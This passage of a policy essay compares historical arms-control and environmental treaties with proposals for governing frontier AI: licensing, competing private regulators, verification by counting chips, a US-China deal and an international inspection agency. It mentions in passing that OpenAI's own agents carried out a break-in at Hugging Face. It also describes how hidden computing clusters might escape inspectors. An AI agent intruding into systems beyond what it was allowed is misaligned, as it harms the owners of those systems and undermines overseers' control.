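One way to shorten the delay is to agree on a response in advance and attach it to a trigger. Chatham House describes a system that regulators adopted for the largest banks after 2008. They score each bank, and a score above a threshold automatically brings closer supervision and requirements to do more planning and hold more capital, without a new law each time a bank grows.

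For AI, a test result could trigger a rule. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, so a rule tied to its results would be weeks late rather than years late. But models become too capable for existing tests to measure well. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. It has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure. Companies may also split up or relabel systems to stay below a threshold, as *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) predicts.

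A legislature could avoid fixed numerical thresholds by applying a rule to, say, the five most capable models at any time. Such a rule would never need updating, but it would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as five more capable ones appeared.

Expiry dates address Collingridge's half of the problem, because early mistakes are easier to correct if a law lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it. The American record with them is uneven. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It let its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004. An expiry date guarantees that the decision will come up again, but legislators may still not look at the evidence. It also gives the rule's opponents an advantage, since they only need to prevent a vote.

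Delegation lets experts update the details while the law stays the same. The EU's missed deadlines show that this can move the delay from the parliament to a committee. The Commission was quicker with the code of practice for general-purpose models, which it published in July 2025, just before the duties began to apply. But a developer that follows the code doesn't get the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would bring, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any such standards. Among the frameworks that Kolt and colleagues compare, too, the ones that are easy to change tend to be weak or short-lived. The American standards institute calls its framework for managing AI risk a "living document", but the framework isn't binding.

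Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early on incomplete evidence and to keep revising their rules as they learn. They compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which does much more good before the disease has spread than after everyone is sure how bad it is. For instance, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, instead of waiting for the final report.

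The argument depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a month, and without it a $1 million harm will double every month. After ten months the safeguard has cost $20 million, while the harm would have passed $1 billion. The safeguard is worth having if there is even a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real. If the harm instead grew by $1 million a month, it would reach only $11 million, and the safeguard would cost more than it saved even if the danger were certain.

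Kolt and colleagues accept this limit and tell regulators to ask whether a risk is likely to spread exponentially. The risk from a model that can copy itself or attack connected computer systems might well spread that way. Unfair decisions by a hiring program probably wouldn't, because they reach more people only as more employers use the program. So the EU may have been right to delay its high-risk rules while keeping the duties it places on developers of the most capable models.

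Kolt and colleagues are less convincing on discretion. They don't consider it a defect that laws with update mechanisms rarely specify what information should prompt a change, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. The American orders of June 2026 show the risk of such openness when officials needn't explain themselves. An expiry date could help here too. An emergency order might take effect at once but lapse after 30 days unless the regulator published its reasons and a court could review them. Under this rule, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Anthropic on 12 June, and it wouldn't have had to explain why, because the order lasted only 19 days. The regulator should therefore also have to publish at least a summary of its reasons whenever it lifts an order.

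## What treaties on dangerous technologies achieved

A rule can be adopted in time and still change nothing, and treaties seem especially likely to fail in this way. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of law and global health at York University in Toronto, published the broadest test so far of whether treaties work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*.

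### What 224 evaluations found

Countries have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. Hoffman's team went through 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations, according to Hoffman's own summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the team ended up analysing 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

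*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their members intended. It found no measurable effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and the paper links it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

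Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country can raise its own tariffs when a partner cheats.

Treaties negotiated by many countries tended to have weaker effects, and Poirier told Nautilus that those with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better. This pattern supports the historical premise more directly than the lifespans of empires do, because it relates ineffectiveness to the number of parties. But as Poirier acknowledges, countries in a small group may already think alike. If so, cutting a treaty's membership from 190 to five wouldn't necessarily make the remaining five behave better.

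The effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent when a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations and the attention they attract may matter more than the legal duty. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are about to change their policies anyway, in which case the treaty did not cause the change.

The team's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, planned comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of members, so these results aren't just patterns that somebody noticed afterwards. The method still has three weaknesses:

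- To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each one to a Z-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A study with four times as much data will typically have half the standard error and so twice the Z-statistic, even if the treaty's effect is exactly the same. Trade researchers often have records for thousands of pairs of countries, which may make trade treaties look better than others.
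- Evaluations often compare members with non-members. If a treaty protects the ozone layer, non-members benefit too, so the comparison misses much of what the treaty achieved.
- The review left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes most American and Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons.

"No measurable effect" can therefore mean either that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well enough. Individual cases can't settle which is true, but they give a better idea of why governments kept some agreements and broke others.

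### A plan to abolish the bomb

The Baruch Plan of 1946 aimed to end national control of all atomic weapons, and it needed both the United States and the Soviet Union to take part. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The American experts who first proposed this thought inspectors alone could not reliably catch a government diverting material from its own factories.

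The gain from cheating would have been enormous, because a country that secretly kept five atomic weapons when nobody else had any could have threatened everybody else. The Security Council would have punished cheaters, and no member could have vetoed the punishment.

The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic bombs before discussing inspections, the reverse of the order in the American plan. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

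### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has the more modest aim of stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. The essential parties are those five, which could supply the technology, and the few dozen countries with enough money and industry to build a weapon.

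The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Chesterman's model for an AI agency, checks that countries keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. This works much better for declared material than for secret programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working towards a bomb, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The agency responded with stricter rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

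A country with powerful enemies can gain a lot by cheating, and the penalty is uncertain. The IAEA's board can report a member to the Security Council, but any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto action there. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, but nobody was willing or able to stop the country. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

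Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine. Three of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only country that joined, left and built a bomb.

The NPT probably explains only part of why nuclear weapons spread so little. American protection made a bomb less attractive to allies such as West Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped end weapons research in South Korea and Taiwan. Kennedy's figure was also a warning of what might happen if his efforts at arms control failed, rather than a neutral forecast.

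The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has done less for disarmament, which the nuclear powers promised to negotiate. The number of warheads worldwide fell from roughly 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 in January 2026, but most of that fall came from American and Russian decisions. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. In May 2026 a conference of the treaty's members deadlocked over Iran. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each deadlocked over a single regional issue.

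### What inspectors can see in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

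The uranium that Iran had already enriched is a bigger worry. The IAEA's last estimate before the attack was about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 264 kg of the isotope that bombs need. The agency treats 25 kg of that isotope as enough for one bomb, so with further enrichment Iran would have enough for about ten.

Nobody outside Iran can confirm where its uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only site the IAEA inspected in the last quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Nuclear facilities were among the targets in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran may leave the NPT. The head of its parliament's security committee says members are ready to pass the necessary law as soon as the leadership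 decides, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported on 23 November.

The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. They also ended the International Atomic Energy Agency's ability to track Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks, other governments had a good idea of how much Iran had, but disagreed about what to do. The plants are now less of a threat, but governments know much less about the stockpile.

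### A two-party treaty that lapsed

New START, a treaty in force between the United States and Russia from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It had only two parties and unusually thorough verification, with up to 18 inspections a year on each side and regular exchanges of data. Cheating offered little, because ten hidden warheads would have raised an arsenal by less than 1 per cent, and the other side could have responded by building more weapons too. Under a ban such as the Baruch Plan, ten hidden bombs would have made a country the world's only nuclear power. A limit is therefore much easier to verify than a ban, because inspectors can miss a few weapons without putting anyone in serious danger.

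The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) observed in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that, for the first time in decades, neither country had a treaty limit on its long-range nuclear weapons. They also mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

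Russia had offered to keep the limits, but Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable. Trump said China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons and offered to stop its own build-up in return. Xi's statement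 did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which might be a small opening for talks on limits.

New START shows that a treaty can fail even with few parties and good inspections. It broke down because of the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the treaty's terms. China's growing arsenal also made Washington less willing to renew a limit that applied only to the United States and Russia, so China's participation had become essential.

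### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons. It needs the participation of every country whose laboratories could make such weapons, and the number of these countries has grown as biology has become cheaper. The convention has no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

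The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that took formal custody of the Biological Weapons Convention, and after signing it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how big the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

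The Soviet Union hoped to gain a powerful weapon that the United States had given up. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has a similar aim and roughly the same membership, about 190 countries. Its essential parties are the countries with stockpiles of chemical weapons or a large chemical industry. Inspectors from its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, visit chemical plants and watch members destroy their weapons. Members that break the rules can lose their voting rights, and countries that stay out can't buy certain chemicals from those that have joined. Most armies had little to gain by cheating, because soldiers can wear masks and the wind can blow gas back at the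 side that released it.

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013, gave up 1,300 tonnes, and then used sarin and chlorine against its own people. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the inspection agency said there might be more than 100 further sites to examine. Inspectors can miss a great deal, but they exposed Syria's cheating within a few years, while Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention stayed largely hidden for more than a decade.

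The two treaties differed in more than their inspections, so this comparison may overstate how much inspections help. The CWC came into force after the Cold War, when the main rivals trusted each other more. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of gas, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the BWC, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. The BWC may therefore lack inspections partly because biological weapons are so hard to find.

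### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 aimed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. A small number of companies in a few rich countries made most of these chemicals, so at first the treaty could work if only a few countries joined. More countries had to join as poorer ones began to make CFCs, and from 1990 a fund helped the poorer countries pay for the switch away from them.

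Members of the Montreal Protocol report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions soon fell again.

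The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out by banning its members from trading CFCs with them. Cheap substitutes soon made cheating less profitable. Members have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covers, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by around 2040.

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or $65 for every dollar spent. In Barrett's model, this means *b* was greater than *c*, so the United States had reason to act whatever other countries did.

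The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–12. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, contrasted it with the Montreal Protocol and cited an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, or about 4 cents for every dollar spent. More recent estimates of climate damage are much higher, but at the time American politicians could plausibly say that the treaty was a bad deal for their voters.

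The largest emitters were essential to the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it and China had no target under it. National reports made emissions fairly easy to check. A country could gain a lot by cheating or staying out, because it could keep using cheap coal and oil. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, which didn't deter a country that didn't plan to accept another target. Canada withdrew before the first period ended. Countries that kept their targets generally met them, partly because Soviet-era industry had collapsed, but annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

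The Paris Agreement of 2015 got nearly every country to join by letting each one set its own target. Members must report their progress but face no penalty for missing their targets. Barrett has tested a design of this kind in an experimental game, and naming and shaming did little to avoid catastrophe, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. He thinks countries want some assurance that others will contribute, which Paris doesn't give them. Expected warming has fallen since 2015, but cheap solar power and batteries explain some of that, and it's hard to say how much the agreement sped up their progress. Global emissions are still higher than when governments adopted the agreement.

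### Whether scale explains the results

| Agreement and aim | Essential parties | Verification | Gain from cheating | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan: abolish national atomic weapons | Two | International ownership of the industry | Enormous | Security Council action without a veto | No agreement |
| NPT: stop the spread of nuclear weapons | A few dozen | Inspections, mainly of declared material | Large for countries with powerful enemies | Security Council action, subject to veto | Nine nuclear-armed states, including one former member |
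| New START: limit American and Russian arsenals | Two, later arguably three | Inspections and data exchange | Small | The other side could build more | Limits for 15 years, then expiry |
| BWC: ban biological weapons | Every country with capable laboratories | None | Large, in Soviet eyes | Security Council action, subject to veto | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| CWC: ban chemical weapons | Countries with stockpiles or a large chemical industry | Inspections | Small for most armies | Loss of votes, and trade limits on non-members | All declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated |
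| Montreal: phase out CFCs | A few producers at first | National reports and air measurements | Small once substitutes were cheap | Trade bans on non-members | About 99 per cent phased out |
| Kyoto and Paris: limit greenhouse gases | All the large emitters | National reports | Large | Weak under Kyoto, none under Paris | Emissions rose |

The number of members explains very little about how well these treaties worked. The NPT, BWC, CWC, Montreal Protocol and Paris Agreement each have about 190 to 200 members, yet their results differ widely. Of the two cases that began with only two essential parties, one was a plan that never took effect and the other was a treaty that has lapsed.

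The number of essential parties explains only a little more of the difference between the Montreal Protocol and climate agreements. The protocol began with a few producers, while climate change involves every country that burns fuel. But China, the United States, India and the European Union account for well over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. These four could make very large cuts by themselves, so the other 190 or so countries can't be the main reason they haven't agreed to do so.

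A large membership does cause trouble when every member has a veto. If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, five members will all accept it 95 per cent of the time, but 190 will do so only 15 per cent of the time. This is one plausible reason NPT conferences keep deadlocking. Talks on a UN plastics treaty also collapsed in August 2025. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a pattern of many meetings and decisions with very little effect.

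Jankovic (2020) presents strict rules and broad membership as a trade-off in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*. The Montreal Protocol achieved both. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which also binds those who voted against it. A treaty's voting rule can therefore matter more than how many members it has.

Good verification seems useful but insufficient. It probably explains some of the difference in results between the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. But inspectors caught North Korea without stopping it, and knowing roughly how much carbon dioxide each country emits hasn't been enough to control emissions. Hoffman's team likewise found that oversight and transparency made no detectable difference by themselves.

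The difficulty of complying fits the treaties' outcomes best. Governments gave up CFCs and nerve gas fairly easily because substitutes or other weapons could do the same job. They have found it much harder to give up coal, or nuclear weapons that might protect them from invasion. But treaties can do more than ban things nobody badly wants, because they can make compliance easier. Once the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market for CFC substitutes, chemical companies had good reason to develop them, and compliance became cheaper for every country.

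Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Four possible causes, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, most of which do not appear in the table. Low costs, workable penalties and good verification also tend to occur together, so the Montreal Protocol is evidence for all three. Even a perfect match between one cause and the outcomes would be weak evidence, because if ten possible causes each predicted a treaty's success no better than a coin toss, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that at least one matched all seven outcomes.

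These examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the Montreal Protocol for working and the Soviet bioweapons programme for being shocking, and overlook many dull treaties with middling results. Any verdict on the NPT is also partly a guess, because it depends on how many countries would have built the bomb without it. The treaty achieved very little if American alliances would have kept the number at nine anyway, but it is one of the most valuable agreements ever made if the number would otherwise have reached 15.

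## How proposals for governing AI fare against these causes of failure

The treaties that worked best required governments to give up things they could easily replace, such as CFCs. Governments badly want frontier AI and have no substitute for it, so an institution that restrains it will face more strain than most. It could fail because too many parties must cooperate, because its administration loses information and grows costly, because insiders capture it, because it faces no outside pressure, or because it makes rules too late. Six leading proposals are each vulnerable to different failures on this list.

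### National licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs government permission to train or release a model above a certain level of capability. Officials test the model and can refuse permission or attach conditions, such as better security. One government can do this alone and has only a few companies to supervise, so the number of parties is not much of a problem.

Capture and delay are more serious. According to Chatham House, France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness. An industry that can persuade a government may not need to capture the regulator. Regulators can also be underfunded even when their work is popular. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the agency that enforces American controls on chip exports, which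 lacks money and modern computer systems even though both parties in Congress support the controls.

Supporters of licensing can reply that it would give officials much better information. The government AI institutes have to ask companies for access, whereas a licensing authority could withhold a license until it gets the information it needs. A company that would lose $100 million in sales for each month of delay has a strong reason to hand over test results it would otherwise keep to itself.

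A licensing authority could reduce the delay by licensing companies instead of models. Dean Ball, who wrote the private governance framework, opposes a central regulator but thinks any regulation should apply to companies, because developers now adjust their models almost every week.

Voters can compare their licensing system's results with those of other countries, which puts some outside pressure on it, but a government may also loosen its rules to attract developers. A regulator might approve every application because companies have learned what it requires, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that it is failing. It would be failing if independent testers kept finding dangerous abilities in licensed models and it changed neither the licences nor its tests. Even a good licensing system would leave a country's citizens exposed to models that foreign companies publish.

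### Private regulators that compete

Ball wants to avoid a single regulator. His framework is a form of polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres make decisions and none is in charge of all the others. It would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety standards.
2. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
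3. In return, victims can't sue the developer for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.
4. A developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards or behaves recklessly.
5. If a private body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since an accident by one client could expose all its other clients to lawsuits. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If one body certified three of the four leading developers, revoking its licence would leave most of the industry unprotected at once, and the commission might well look for an excuse not to do it. Capping each body's market share would make the threat more credible.

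Capture is the main danger, because developers would choose their own regulators. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. Ball acknowledges the risk of capture but argues that competition reduces it, and that private bodies would adopt new technology faster than a government would.

Competition works best when people can see which regulator is doing a better job. This is possible for common harms such as fraud, but very hard for rare disasters. Suppose that one body's clients have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and another's have a 3 per cent chance. After five years, there is still an 82 per cent chance that neither group has had one, in which case the two bodies will look equally good.

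Developers would also escape lawsuits that now give them a reason to prevent misuse. Ball replies that the outcomes of these lawsuits are unpredictable and that only about half of the money reaches victims. One version of the proposal would remove the protection for very large harms, such as property damage above $500 million. The protection would not have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out. The clearest sign of failure would be developers moving to whichever body had the easiest audit.

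### What inspectors can count

Agreements between countries need verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or records that a party keeps its promises. Most proposals start with chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and governments can find and count them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks:

- *Track new chips* from the factory to a registered data centre. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.
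- *Find the chips that already exist.* Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000.
- *Check what the registered chips are doing.*

Whether inspectors can find a hidden cluster depends mainly on its size. The table gives size in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit. The last column gives the time each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that one draft treaty would allow anyone to use in training a model. These times are based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed.

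| Chips | Power | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

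A high limit on training is therefore much easier to verify than a low one. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach it. If it were 10²⁴, a cluster that satellites would probably miss could exceed it in a month.

Inspectors could estimate how much computing a data centre's registered chips had done by measuring its power use. If the company's records accounted for only 80 per cent of that computing, the company would need to explain the rest. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of the declared work. If a company had falsified 5 per cent of its records, rerunning 60 pieces would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record.

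Most of the equipment for verifying agreements on AI isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Cheats could probably get round these until engineers solve several hard problems.

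*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The paper makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites.

Engineers have at least started testing verification tools. Amodo, a company that builds verification hardware, is testing its equipment on one rack of Nvidia chips. A startup called Lucid Computing has a government-funded team attacking its system and publishing the results, including the failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo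 has a commercial interest in being optimistic, and its one-rack test is far smaller in scale than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

### What they can't count

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and researchers can invent many of them on little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips.

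The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The hardware would then fit in roughly a shipping container, rather than a building with cooling towers. A limit on training would have to keep falling to remain effective, and each reduction would make it harder to verify.

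Some proposals would therefore restrict research as well. Scher lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident inspectors at AI companies and software that reviews code. Checking is more feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people currently have the skills to advance the frontier, and because some ideas can be shown to work only in large experiments, which are easier to detect. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are much easier to copy and hide than human researchers.

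Inspections also expose secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They did not agree on a number, and they left underground tests out of the treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that AI could make this problem worse, because software that gets better at detecting violations also gets better at extracting secrets from the same data. The inspected country then allows less access, which leaves more doubt, and the other side demands more access.

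An article in Lawfare proposes using cryptography, which can let one country run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. This could protect the details of how a company trains its models, but governments would still have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept. Daley doubts that anyone has shown that such methods work across a whole system against a hostile state.

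### A US–China agreement

The United States and China could start with a modest agreement. Each would announce any very large training run in advance and let the other monitor it, as Daley suggests. Companies could still build what they liked, but neither government would be taken by surprise. A more ambitious agreement would also limit the size of the runs.

The two governments have agreed to much less so far:

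- In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing, as Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported.
- In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".
- After the Shenzhen meeting in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain, according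 to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The promise about military decisions is one of the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still limited after five years of work. The two governments could exchange knowledge about AI risks now, if each was willing to share it.

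The number of parties is a minor problem at first because only two governments are involved, though other countries would have to join as they caught up. Lost information is a greater threat. Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that several agencies in each country share responsibility for frontier AI and have no settled way of working together. Opponents in any of these agencies could delay an agreement by demanding more certainty than inspectors can provide.

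Supporters reply that early warning is useful to both sides. This is true if each expects the other to catch up eventually. But if a short lead in AI would bring permanent dominance, whoever was ahead would lose by revealing that lead, and better inspections wouldn't change that.

An exit clause might make both governments more willing to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specified what would count as achieving its purpose. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed term while a new organisation works out when the limit could safely be relaxed. A country could leave early on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. But developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend the term preparing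 to race.

The first sign of failure would be that nobody used the new channel after a serious AI incident. Under a fuller agreement, it would be the appearance of a powerful new model that could not have come from any declared training run.

### An international inspection agency

An agency modelled on the IAEA would send inspectors to large computing sites in all its member countries. The workload looks manageable if they inspect only the biggest sites. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. There were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, according to a 2023 estimate that probably missed some.

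Lowering the size limit would require a much larger agency. The same estimate put the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. At the IAEA's rate of about 2.3 activities per site, the agency would have to carry out 23,000 to 69,000 a year. It would need far more inspectors and more levels of management to supervise them, and it would lose information at those levels.

Occasional visits would also miss too much, because a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes. The agency would need devices that monitor the chips all the time. This is one reason to expect it to differ from any existing body. The Alva Myrdal Centre thinks an AI treaty would need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

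Members of an international agency might not use the powers they give it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An agency that depends on its members for money and access also has good reasons not to embarrass the powerful ones, and it has no competitor to expose its mistakes.

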